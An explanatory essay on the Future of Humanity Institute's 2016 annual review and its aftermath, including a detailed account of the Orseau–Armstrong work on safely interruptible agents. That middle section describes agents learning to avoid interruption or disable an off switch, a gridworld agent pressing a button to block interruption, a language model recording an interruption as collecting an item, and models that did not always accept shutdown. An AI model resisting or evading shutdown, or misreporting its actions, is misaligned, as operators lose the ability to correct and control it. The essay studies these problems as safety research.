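# The Future of Humanity Institute's Annual Review for 2016: What It Reported, What It Planned and What Followed

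## What was the Future of Humanity Institute, and what does its 2016 review say?

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects and the dangers that could cut them short. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 and directed it until it closed in April 2024. A gift from James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, funded its first three years and also created a new school for interdisciplinary research at Oxford. FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, though it came to also employ computer scientists and a former United Nations weapons-control official. For years it shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

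FHI worked on human enhancement before it turned to AI. Anders Sandberg, who joined in 2006, begins his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) with an EU-funded project on the ethics of enhancement, in which FHI studied ways of improving memory and thinking. The institute then had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills. By about 2010 they had concluded that enhancement would probably matter less in the coming years than global catastrophes and AI. Bostrom had meanwhile started a book on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller about how machines far more capable than people might arise and why people might fail to control them. While he was writing it, FHI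 hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, and its funding rose substantially after the book's success.

### Four research areas

By 2016 FHI divided its work into four areas. The broadest, macrostrategy, is the study of how present actions affect humanity's long-term outcomes. Much of it was a search for what Bostrom called crucial considerations, facts or arguments that would overturn a whole plan once somebody noticed them. Sandberg compares this to discovering that you have been holding the map upside down. One macrostrategy paper from 2016 argued that societies may protect people too little against rare, large catastrophes compared with small, frequent accidents. Another macrostrategy project dealt with the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers see no sign of other civilisations in so large a universe. The puzzle mattered to FHI because an empty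 sky might mean that civilisations tend to destroy themselves.

The other three areas were narrower. In an update for the first quarter of 2017, the Future of Humanity Institute (2017) described AI safety as research on computer science techniques for building safer AI systems. For example, FHI worked with the AI company DeepMind on how to interrupt a learning machine without teaching it to avoid interruption. AI strategy, which researchers later called AI governance, dealt with how geopolitics, institutions and strategic trends would affect the development of advanced AI. In his main paper of the year in this area, Bostrom examined how openly AI developers should share their work, given that openness builds trust and speeds up some research but also creates risks.

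The fourth area was biotechnology safety, which FHI called "biorisk" a few months later. It concerned especially dangerous pathogens. FHI's 2016 working paper on the subject discussed gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a pathogen new or stronger abilities in order to study it. The paper proposed liability insurance, so that people deciding whether to run an experiment would take into account the cost of a possible accident.

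### The review and its figures

The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* is seven pages long and has roughly 2,600 words. Issa Rice's online *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* dates it to 25 January 2017. A footnote in the timeline gives 31 July 2017 for the web page, but that is probably the date of a later edit, because the *EA Newsletter* (2017), which covers effective altruism (the movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good), had already announced the release on 2 February. The January date also fits the review's text, which mentions a decision that the British government had announced that month.

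The review opens with a short introduction, followed by parts on AI safety, AI strategy, biotechnology safety, macrostrategy, engagement with outside organisations, and money and staff. It closes with a part called "The new year". AI safety, AI strategy and macrostrategy get about 550 words each, and the two AI parts together make up more than two-fifths of the text. Biotechnology safety gets about 200 words, much of it on one new employee, Piers Millett, who had been acting head of the UN unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention. The macrostrategy part also includes work that did not fit elsewhere, including a workshop on building objects atom by atom, several bioethics papers and a book by the research associate Robin Hanson about a world run by computer emulations of human brains.

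FHI reported that it had grown by one third, to "around 24" people. That total is larger than the payroll because it includes research associates as well as research and support staff, and associates often had their main post elsewhere. Allan Dafoe was an associate while an assistant professor at Yale, and Jan Leike remained one after leaving for DeepMind. Growth of one third to 24 implies about 18 people the year before, a gain of six. FHI named seven hires, one temporary appointment and three departures, a net gain of five, which is close enough given that the total was approximate. FHI did not break the total down, so it is unclear how much of the growth was in full-time researchers.

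The second figure is £1.4m "in new pledged funding". A pledge is a promise of money, often spread over several years, so it differs from a year's income. FHI described only one private offer in detail. The donor Luke Ding had offered to pay the full salary of the philosopher William MacAskill for five years, and that of the philosopher Hilary Greaves for four years from mid-2017 if no other funding turned up. FHI did not state whether the £1.4m included this offer.

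Third, FHI wrote that the media had mentioned it around 2,500 times in 2016, by a count from Google News. The total includes an interview in *Wired* in which President Obama discussed Bostrom's work. For 2014, the year *Superintelligence* was published, FHI had reported over 1,000 media pieces about its research. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, since an article can mention an institute without being about its research.

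### The plans for 2017

The review ends with FHI's plans. FHI intended to make AI strategy "an even stronger focus", and was recruiting a leading specialist in international relations, with a strong interest in AI, from an unnamed top US university to help do so. It planned more research into scenarios in which AI arrives unexpectedly soon. It expected its host university to provide another suite of rooms in its office building, Littlegate House. It also wanted more capacity for communications and for "impact", by which it meant getting people outside the institute to apply its ideas.

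Only the recruitment and the office space are concrete enough for an outsider to judge whether they were achieved. The other three have no number or deadline, and almost any amount of work on early AI scenarios, for example, would count as "more". All five served FHI's more general ambition, stated in the review's first and last paragraphs, to become a larger and more focused organisation.

Most of what FHI committed itself to appears outside "The new year", in remarks about unfinished work scattered through the other parts. These remarks vary in strength. The journal *Global Policy* had already accepted Bostrom's paper on openness for publication in 2017. An online textbook by Owain Evans, on modelling agents with computer programs that handle probabilities, was "nearing completion". An article by the philosopher Toby Ord on lessons from the development of the atomic bomb was "forthcoming"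 in a named magazine, although FHI described the text as a working draft. A survey of AI experts' predictions would "likely" appear in 2017. Ord, Sandberg and Eric Drexler were finalising a paper on the Fermi paradox. A workshop on biological engineering was supposed to lead to a peer-reviewed list of the 15 to 20 developments likely to have the greatest impact. Among the less firm plans, Ord had "started preparing to write" a book on existential risk, and MacAskill and Greaves were to set up an Oxford Institute for Effective Altruism that was still only a proposal.

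### How far to trust it

The review is good evidence of what FHI's staff did in 2016 but much weaker evidence of what resulted. Most sentences report an activity, such as finishing a paper, giving a talk or meeting an official. Many of these are easy to verify because FHI named the journal or conference. Readers can also check FHI's claim that a committee of the British Parliament cited its researchers' evidence by reading the committee's report.

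Other statements are too vague to check. FHI wrote that its staff had worked out "top funding ideas" for donors who want to improve the long-term future, that they had presented these to a large foundation, some major donors and a government agency, and that some of the ideas had "already been adopted". It didn't name the ideas or who adopted them. FHI also listed dozens of organisations it had "engaged with", from Barclays to the UN's humanitarian office, but said little about what the contact was about.

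The review also contains no budget or statement of spending. FHI published an expected figure for 2017, about £1.3m, but only in its next quarterly update. FHI also didn't review whether it had carried out any earlier plans. The review includes no failed projects or disappointing results. The nearest thing is a study of neural interfaces as a tool for AI safety, which FHI called "partially finished".

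None of this is unusual in a short report written partly with donors in mind. But a sister organisation showed in the same season that another way was possible. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, worked on the mathematical theory behind AI safety and ran a colloquium with FHI in 2016. In its own review of that year, MIRI (2017) set the progress it had predicted in each research area beside the progress it thought it had made:

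| Research area | Predicted for 2016 | Reported for 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction (including how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements) | sizable | sizable |
| Decision theory (what a rational agent should choose) | modest | modest |
| Vingean reflection (how a reasoner can trust its own later or more capable versions) | limited | modest to strong |
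| Error tolerance (keeping designers' mistakes correctable) | modest | limited |
| Value specification (giving a machine the goals its makers intend) | modest | weak to modest |

MIRI fell short in the two areas to which it had planned to give more weight that year. One reason it gave was that its researchers had spent too much time writing up results, which its director, Nate Soares, counted among the main errors of 2016. It listed goals from 2015 that it had still not met, such as a core research team of about ten (it had seven). It also reported that reviews of its work by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had been "generally quite critical". It raised $2,285,200, up from $1,584,109 the year before, but admitted that its autumn appeal had missed an initial target of $750,000.

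MIRI's scores are also flawed, because the people who did the research graded it themselves, using words like "modest" and "sizable" that they did not define. Still, readers can learn from MIRI's review which plans slipped and why, which they can't from FHI's.

Some papers are also counted in both documents. MIRI presented *Safely Interruptible Agents*, the best-known product of FHI's work with DeepMind, as one of its own two papers at a leading AI conference, because Armstrong was a MIRI research associate as well as an FHI fellow. The other paper, on a problem in game theory, is also in FHI's review, because Leike was an FHI associate. Both institutes also listed *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a paper on decision theory by one researcher from each. This is fair, since the work was joint, but it means that the list of papers in either review overstates what that institute produced alone.

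A few years earlier, FHI had reported on its work better than MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. When Kaj Sotala (2011) compared the two for donors in *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, he used an FHI achievements report, but MIRI had no equivalent and he had to collect most of its record from its blog. Rice's chronology shows that FHI's own reporting was uneven. It published four short progress reports in 2006 and 2007, an achievements report in July 2007, an annual report for the year to September 2009 that included an account of donations, and the report for 2008 to 2010 that Sotala used. Sandberg repeats the July 2007 report's counts of output: 40 journal papers in under two years, with 32 more in preparation, as well as 43 other articles and book chapters and five books. He adds that a fair amount of this research may have been done to satisfy grants. After the 2008 to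 2010 report, FHI published no report for several years, then a single paragraph about 2014 and nothing for 2015.

No annual review seems to have followed the one for 2016. Rice meant the chronology to include every such document, and it lists none after January 2017. FHI instead published quarterly updates, which it had begun doing in 2016. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) kept the same four research areas. So FHI had no annual report at the end of 2017 in which to review its plans one by one. The long retrospective came only when FHI closed. Sandberg wrote it and warned in the preamble that it would be neither unbiased nor complete.

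## What did the AI safety work with DeepMind produce, and where did it lead?

FHI had been in contact with DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, since soon after the company was founded. Sandberg includes a photograph of Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, speaking at an FHI conference in January 2011. By 2016, according to FHI, researchers from the two organisations met every week and held a monthly seminar on technical AI safety that alternated between Oxford and London. At the latest seminar before the review, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind presented his work on models of agents, and FHI's Owain Evans led a discussion of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a proposal in which a machine has to find out what its user wants instead of starting with a fixed goal.

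FHI was generous in writing that the collaboration had led to "a series of internationally recognized papers". Only two of the AI safety papers in the review clearly have authors from both FHI and DeepMind: *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and FHI's Stuart Armstrong, and a prize-winning paper by Jan Leike, Orseau and two academics on how agents can learn to act well in unknown environments.

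Contact with DeepMind continued through 2017, although FHI's updates for that year no longer mention weekly meetings. Early in the year, FHI was still holding the monthly seminars with DeepMind, and Armstrong was extending his work on interruptibility (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). FHI reported that by the summer Armstrong had several projects under way with DeepMind researchers, and Toby Ord was also collaborating with the company. At the time of the next update, Eric Drexler was taking part in a series of seminars with DeepMind (Future of Humanity Institute, 2017). Leike, by then at DeepMind, was writing a paper with Armstrong on how machines could learn human values. Another photograph in Sandberg's history shows Leike at a discussion of AI safety in FHI's offices on 20 January 2018.

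The partnership also gave FHI credibility. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI's researchers began publishing at AI conferences partly in response. Even Open Philanthropy, soon to be FHI's largest funder, doubted the institute's skill in machine learning. A joint paper with DeepMind at a leading conference was a good answer to these doubts, and Hassabis and his co-founder Shane Legg both promoted it on Twitter.

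### How interruptions distort learning

A reinforcement learning agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and learns which actions bring the most reward in the long run. It usually gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a discount factor once for each step of delay.

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then somebody has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore yields only 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The operator only wanted to keep the robot dry, but the learning algorithm treats the interruptions as part of the task. For the same reason, an agent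 that had the means might learn to disable its off switch.

Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the interrupted episodes from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Armstrong had earlier proposed giving the agent a reward to compensate it for an interruption. That proposal dealt with only one interruption, and the operator of a learning robot may have to interrupt it repeatedly.

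Their own solution starts by treating an interruption as a change to the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, rather than as part of the environment. During an interruption, the agent temporarily follows a different policy, such as "stop moving" or "step back from the cliff". The designers specify what triggers the switch, what the replacement policy is, and the probability θ that the switch takes effect once somebody has pressed the button.

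The stop button has to fail sometimes because the agent needs those failures to learn. If an operator stopped the robot every time it reached a certain doorway, the robot would never find out what lay beyond. So θ, the probability that the button works, starts below 1 and has to rise towards 1 over time.

Orseau and Armstrong can then define safe interruptibility. An agent with policy π has this property if, whatever the trigger and the replacement policy, there is a schedule for θ, rising to 1, under which

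V(best, hₜ) − V(π, hₜ) → 0 as t → ∞.

Here hₜ is everything that has happened up to step t, including the interruptions. V(π, hₜ) is the expected discounted reward from then on if the agent followed its own policy and nobody interrupted it again. V(best, hₜ) is the highest expected discounted reward that any policy could achieve under the same condition. The definition requires the agent to eventually act as though nobody will interrupt it again, however often people have done so before. A weaker version only requires the gap between the two values, averaged over time, to shrink to zero.

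An example with two states shows how an agent can fail. In state 1, action *a* gives a reward of 1 and moves the agent to state 2, while action *b* gives 0.9 and keeps it in state 1. In state 2, action *a* again gives 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take *b*, which gives 0. The discount factor is 0.5.

Without interruptions, the best policy is to always choose *a*, which is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always choosing *b* in state 1 is worth 0.9 + 0.45 + 0.225 + … = 1.8. If interruptions in state 2 take effect at least half the time, the first step after choosing *a* gives a reward of 1, but the next gives at most 0.5 on average, which the discount reduces to 0.25. Even if every later step gave the full 1, those steps would add only 0.5, so choosing *a* is worth at most 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore chooses *b* and never enters state 2, so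 the operator never gets a chance to interrupt it. It also stays 0.2 below the best uninterrupted policy forever, so it doesn't meet the definition.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run value of taking action a in state s. After each step, which pays a reward r and leads to a new state s′, they move the estimate a little towards a target. With γ as the discount factor, the targets are:

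- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) among all actions a′ available in s′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the agent actually takes next

Suppose the agent has just moved from state 1 to state 2, and an interruption forces it to take *b*. Sarsa puts the low value of *b* into its target, and over many visits its estimate for entering state 2 falls to 1.75 or less. It then prefers to stay in state 1, which is worth 1.8. Q-learning uses the value of the best action in state 2, whichever action the agent took. Its estimates approach 2 for *a* and 1.9 for *b* (0.9 now, plus half of the 2 available afterwards), so it keeps choosing *a*. Interruptions change how often Q-learning visits each state but not the values it finally learns, provided that it keeps trying every action in every state.

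Q-learning is "off-policy" because it can learn about the best policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy" because it learns the value of the policy it actually follows. To fix Sarsa, Orseau and Armstrong changed one term, so that the algorithm computes its target using a next action, a′, drawn from the agent's own policy rather than from the interrupted behaviour. They proved that this version, Safe-Sarsa, is safely interruptible.

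They also proved the weaker property for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate. Nobody could build this agent, because no computer could carry out its calculations. It is a counterexample to the worry, raised by Bostrom and others, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown because it would lose reward.

### What the guarantee leaves out

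The Oxford Martin School's *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety* (2016) announced the work on 8 June, and more than a hundred media articles mentioned it. MIRI (2016) called the coverage "often hyperbolic". Newspapers wrote about Google's "big red button" for stopping dangerous AI. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) called this misleading in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They noted that although installing a kill switch is easy, it is hard to train an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it.

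Even so, the guarantee is narrow. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper about the incentives of AI systems to avoid human override, describes it as "algorithm-specific and asymptotic". It holds only in the limit of endless training, and until then the button is designed to fail some of the time. On the schedule that Orseau and Armstrong chose for their idealised agent, it would still fail about 7% of the time after a million steps. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules account for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that practical systems could use faster ones.

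The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa also assume a finite number of states, each of which the agent can reach from any other, so no mistake is permanent. The proofs therefore exclude irreversible actions, even though Orseau and Armstrong recommend interrupting a robot partly to prevent them.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the designers have given the agent the right reward. If they haven't, safe interruptibility may even be unhelpful, since an agent that learns nothing from interruptions will return to the same harmful behaviour after each one. Indifference is also the wrong response to some interruptions. If a robot's owners switch it off at 2 a.m. every night, they will want it to put down whatever it is carrying first. Orseau and Armstrong thought that scheduled interruptions might need a completely different solution.

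For these reasons, MIRI presented the paper as formalising one part of a broader idea, corrigibility. Safe interruptibility only requires that an agent not learn to obstruct its operators, while corrigibility also requires it to treat itself as possibly flawed and help them correct or replace it.

### Several agents, gridworlds and language models

El Mhamdi and colleagues extended the idea to several agents that learn at once. They imagined two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front and Bob behind. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, which leaves Adam able to brake but afraid to do so. Giving each car a safely interruptible algorithm of the kind described in 2016 would not solve this, because each car also learns from interruptions to the other.

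The original definition doesn't work for multiple agents either, because the best policy for one agent depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues instead required that interruptions leave exploration intact and not affect how an agent updates its estimates after a given experience. Agents that observe everyone's actions can meet this condition with a rule like Q-learning's. Agents that see only their own actions can fail to meet it even in very simple games, but they can succeed if they are notified of each interruption and discard the affected experiences. Orseau and Armstrong had warned against deleting data, but it is safe under the right conditions.

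DeepMind turned the theory into an experiment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which Orseau co-wrote. The paper introduced a set of small test worlds on grids like chessboards. Each world has a visible reward, from which the agent learns, and some also have a separate hidden score for what the designers want. In the off-switch world, the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one per step. Its path runs through a cell where, half the time, an interruption holds it until the episode ends. It can disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button. The hidden score counts only uninterrupted episodes, so an agent gains nothing on it by pressing the button and loses a few points for the detour.

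The researchers trained two agents for a million steps each. A2C, which is on-policy, learned to press the button. Rainbow, an off-policy descendant of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theorem implied, but only after a small change to its code. The interruption replaced the agent's move to the left with a move up, which left it in the same cell. The change made Rainbow record the move that took place. Without it, Rainbow would have learned that moving left gets it stuck, so the theorem's result can fail in practice if an agent records the wrong move.

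Another of the gridworlds revealed a drawback of off-policy learning. It contains a flask of whisky that makes the agent move mostly at random after drinking it. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning values each state as if the agent will act perfectly from then on. That assumption keeps interruptions from influencing what a Q-learning agent learns, but it also means the agent doesn't account for damage to itself. When the researchers switched Rainbow to Sarsa's update rule, it learned to avoid the whisky.

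In June 2026 Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran text versions of the same worlds with four language models. They showed the models the grid and the available moves but didn't tell them the goal or the rewards. The highest possible score in the off-switch world was roughly 40 on both measures:

| Model | Hidden safety score | Visible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 41.27 | −1.64 |
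| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 30.41 | −8.92 |
| GPT-5-mini | −17.77 | −33.36 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | −45.92 | −46.55 |

When Çağatan and Zhao read the reasoning of Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which seemed to have passed perfectly, they found that it had treated the interruption cell as an item to collect. It walked straight in and recorded the interruption as picking up the item. The low scores are just as hard to interpret. Pressing the button lowers the score by only a few points, so GPT-5-mini's −17.77 must come mostly from failing to reach the goal rather than from resisting interruption.

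The experiment also doesn't test the 2016 theorem, which is about what agents learn from repeated interruptions. Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models on four of the gridworlds, but not on the off-switch world. They used a method that adjusts a model's behaviour directly, without a table of values, and Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether methods of that type can easily be made safe. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) found that current language models mostly accept shutdown in more realistic work, but that none of the seven they tested did so every time.

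Interruptibility has since entered general guidance on AI safety. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists it among its principles for AI agents, but defines it more broadly than Orseau and Armstrong did. Under its definition, operators should be able to pause, redirect and stop an agent and reverse its actions, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the controls. The document recommends building these controls outside the agent's reasoning. This safeguard relies on the agent being unable to interfere, whereas Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent that never learns a reason to interfere.

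### The other AI safety projects

Evans finished his online textbook in early 2017. Sandberg describes it as part of FHI's research on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's values from their behaviour. Evans also co-wrote the survey of AI researchers that FHI had expected to publish that year.

His team's two papers on human oversight complement the work on interruptibility. Orseau and Armstrong assumed that an operator would intervene and studied what an agent learns from it, while Evans and his colleagues studied how people can intervene in time to prevent accidents during training. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, presented at a workshop in 2016 and posted online in early 2017, set out a general framework for human input and explored what guarantees against catastrophic accidents it might allow. *Trial without Error* followed in the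 summer of 2017, with two FHI interns, William Saunders and Girish Sastry, as its first authors. Leike and colleagues cite it as an example of training a fail-safe policy to override an agent that is about to break a safety rule. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites both *Trial without Error* and *Safely Interruptible Agents*.

There is less record of the study of neural interfaces as a tool for AI safety, which the review called partially finished. Sandberg worked on it with a visiting researcher, Devi Borg, but doesn't mention it in his account of FHI's AI safety research.

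Drexler's project grew the most. In 2016 he was working on a model in which AI improves through the gradual automation of research and development, rather than through a single machine that rewrites itself. During 2017 he expanded this into a set of documents with limited circulation, which he planned to present to DeepMind at the end of the year. The result was *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which argued that people could get most of the benefits of very advanced AI from a broad range of specialised services, with little need for agents that pursue goals of their own. If so, fewer systems would have reason to resist an off switch. Sandberg writes that the report anticipated many later developments in language models. That is partly true, since people use these models as services for a wide range of tasks. But developers have also turned them into agents that carry out long plans,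 which is why the Singapore document has a principle on interrupting them.

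## What did FHI plan in AI strategy and policy, and what came of it?

FHI was recruiting an international relations specialist for its work on AI strategy. This was probably Allan Dafoe, a Yale political scientist and FHI research associate, who came to work at the institute later in 2017. In 2016 he had written a working paper with Bostrom and set up a research group on the global politics of AI with Carrick Flynn, FHI's research project manager. According to FHI, the group had eleven research members and more than thirty volunteers.

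Dafoe initially came to FHI on a year's sabbatical. The Future of Humanity Institute reported that by autumn 2017 he was organising the strategy team with Flynn and writing a research agenda. The team included Ben Garfinkel, who studied historical cases relevant to governing AI, and Jade Leung, a new doctoral student in international relations. At the end of the year, FHI launched its Governance of AI Program (GovAI). The Future of Humanity Institute (2018) named Bostrom and Dafoe as the program's co-directors.

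### From research agenda to independent centre

*AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out what the new field should study, in three parts: what AI may be able to do and how soon; how companies, governments and the public will compete or cooperate over it; and what arrangements people would ideally choose for managing it.

Dafoe asked readers to imagine that a leading laboratory expects, with a big push, to reach superhuman abilities in fields such as persuasion or cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months, and to consider what the laboratory and governments should do. He listed four ways in which such a period could end in catastrophe. Surveillance and automated weapons could make dictatorships almost impossible to remove. A great power might start a war to stop a rival from getting ahead. Developers might build very capable systems that don't share human values, especially if they are racing. Even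 without a sudden disaster, constant competition might force everyone to give up what they value to keep up. Dafoe deliberately didn't rank the problems, so the agenda was more useful as an introduction for new researchers than as a plan of work.

GovAI became FHI's largest team and left Oxford in 2021. Sandberg attributes the departure to restrictions imposed by the Philosophy Faculty, but the immediate cause was DeepMind's offer of a senior post to Dafoe. Oxford wouldn't let him hold both positions, and GovAI's status as an Oxford centre depended on his position there. The two explanations are compatible, since the group had already considered becoming a non-profit to reduce its administrative burden. Garfinkel took over as acting director and Dafoe became president. By July 2024, according to his own biography, Dafoe was director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, where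 his work included tests for dangerous capabilities.

GovAI has since grown to about the size of the whole of FHI at its peak. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives a staff of 40 at the end of 2025, up from around 30 a year earlier. GovAI spent $11.9m in 2025, almost twice as much as in 2024, whereas FHI had expected to spend about £1.3m on all its work in 2017. GovAI received 18,000 applications for its three-month fellowships, and the report gives both 74 and 81 as the number of fellows hosted. The group moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and planned an office in Washington for 2026.

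GovAI also had some influence. It advised AI companies on their safety policies, and its research director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. About 60% of its former fellows had a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. FHI therefore did what it had promised in AI strategy, although much of the growth came after GovAI left FHI.

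### Should AI developers share their work?

Bostrom's paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* appeared in *Global Policy* in May 2017, as FHI had announced. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean that developers release their code and publish their scientific ideas as soon as they can.

Bostrom thought openness was good for society in the short term. Any number of people can use the same program, so sharing spreads existing techniques at little cost. The effect over several years is harder to predict, because a company that can't keep an idea to itself has less reason to pay for research. But companies have selfish reasons to publish. The best young researchers want to work where they can build a reputation, and a company that publishes an invention still has a head start while rivals copy it. Bostrom's best guess was that a developer who chose to be somewhat more open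 would speed up progress, but that a law or social norm requiring openness could speed it up or slow it down.

For the long term, he considered two problems: how to make very advanced AI do what its designers intend, and how to get the people who control it to use it for the common good. He thought a closer race between developers mattered more here than faster progress. If everybody has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, and the leader's advantage shrinks.

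Suppose the leading developer needs six months to build and test a safety mechanism after the rest of its system is finished. With a one-year lead it can do this and stay ahead, but with a one-month lead it would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. The more developers are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the safeguards.

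Bostrom also considered the best-known argument for openness, made by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, who had said that the best defence against misuse was to give AI to as many people as possible so that no small group would have all the power. Bostrom agreed that openness makes such a monopoly less likely. But he worried that many independent powers would find it harder to coordinate, which could be disastrous if some future technology made attack much easier than defence. His example was a microbe that is cheap to engineer but very expensive to protect against.

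He also did not think that many AI systems would necessarily keep one another in check. He pointed out that competition among humans did little to help the other hominid species. Systems built from shared code might also all have the same flaw.

One important safety advantage of openness is that outsiders can examine the work. Bostrom thought developers could fool themselves more easily about a system's safety than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. He concluded that developers should share safety techniques and generally be open about their goals and how they govern themselves. Sharing code and science is less risky early on than when very advanced AI is close.

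A developer could therefore start open and close later, so its early openness doesn't guarantee that it will share the benefits of advanced AI. This problem has since arisen with OpenAI. Bostrom described openness as part of OpenAI's brand, but within a few years the company was keeping the weights of its strongest models private. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and modify the model.

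The dispute is now mostly about whether to release model weights. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published by GovAI, lists outside scrutiny, faster progress and less concentrated control as benefits of releasing them, and misuse as a growing danger. A developer also can't take weights back once others have copied them. The leading American companies mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released strong models for anyone to download. Bostrom's argument about the race therefore has an international side, which he treated only briefly. A country can't keep its lead by closing its own models if a rival publishes models nearly as good.

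### The unfinished papers

*Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, FHI's other major strategy paper of 2016, took longer to reach its final form. In it, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn asked what is unusual about superintelligence as a policy problem and which considerations should therefore count for more than usual. For example, a project to build superintelligence could endanger everybody, which strengthens the case for giving everybody a share of the benefits.

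By 2018 the paper had a new title, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI: A Vector Field Approach*, and in 2020 it appeared in an Oxford University Press volume on the ethics of AI. In mathematics, a vector field assigns a direction to every point in a space. Bostrom and his co-authors similarly wanted to tell people with very different political starting points which way to move, without first getting them to agree on an ideal destination. This makes the advice widely applicable but abstract, and they left the design of specific policies to later work.

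The workshop on "bad actors" took place in February 2017, as planned. The Future of Humanity Institute reported over 30 participants and promised a report. Miles Brundage of FHI and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk led the work on the report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out a year later with 26 authors. It looked about five years ahead and predicted that AI would make existing attacks cheaper, allow new ones, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. For instance, a criminal who wants to write a convincing fraudulent email to a particular person first has to find out about the victim, and AI could do this for thousands of victims at once.

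The report recommended that policymakers work closely with technical researchers and that researchers consider misuse when deciding what to study. It also recommended borrowing practices from computer security, such as hiring people to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. On Bostrom's question, it suggested that researchers in especially sensitive areas could assess the risks of a result before deciding how much of it to publish. In 2019 OpenAI, where several of the report's authors worked, at first withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse.

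The report's broad forecast was right. Criminals have used AI to write fraudulent messages and imitate voices, and at the start of 2026 GovAI wrote of increasingly notable cases of AI in both cyberattack and cyberdefence. But a forecast of "more and better attacks" is easy to meet, and the report put no numbers on it.

Brundage's model of openness is harder to trace. In 2016 he had a game-theoretic version, in which each developer chooses the best response to the others, and was turning it into a computer simulation. He was still working on it in early 2017, but neither FHI's later updates that year nor Sandberg's account of FHI's work on AI governance mentions it. It may have become part of Brundage's doctoral dissertation at Arizona State University, where he thanks David Kristoffersson, whom FHI had employed temporarily in 2016, for engineering help with one of several formal modelling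 projects.

Brundage moved to OpenAI in 2018, led policy research there and left in 2024. He then founded an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. He had worked on a related problem in 2017, when he began a paper on how to verify and enforce agreements on AI safety.

Toby Ord's paper on the atomic bomb came out much later than planned. FHI had announced it as forthcoming in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but GovAI published it as a report in 2022, a year after GovAI left Oxford. By then, Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe had taken up the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons in a 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control.

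### What AI researchers expected

FHI's survey of AI experts appeared in 2017, as expected. Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans contacted everyone who published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Of these 1,634 researchers, 352 replied, or about one in five. The main question was when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, which the survey defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, or by about 2061.

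This figure became famous, and Altmetric, a company that tracks mentions of research, ranked the paper as the 16th most discussed of 2017. But when asked about jobs, the researchers gave a 50% chance that within 122 years machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two events are nearly the same, so a gap of 77 years suggests that many respondents had no settled view and that the wording influenced their answers. The Future of Humanity Institute warned that such surveys "are not necessarily accurate forecasts".

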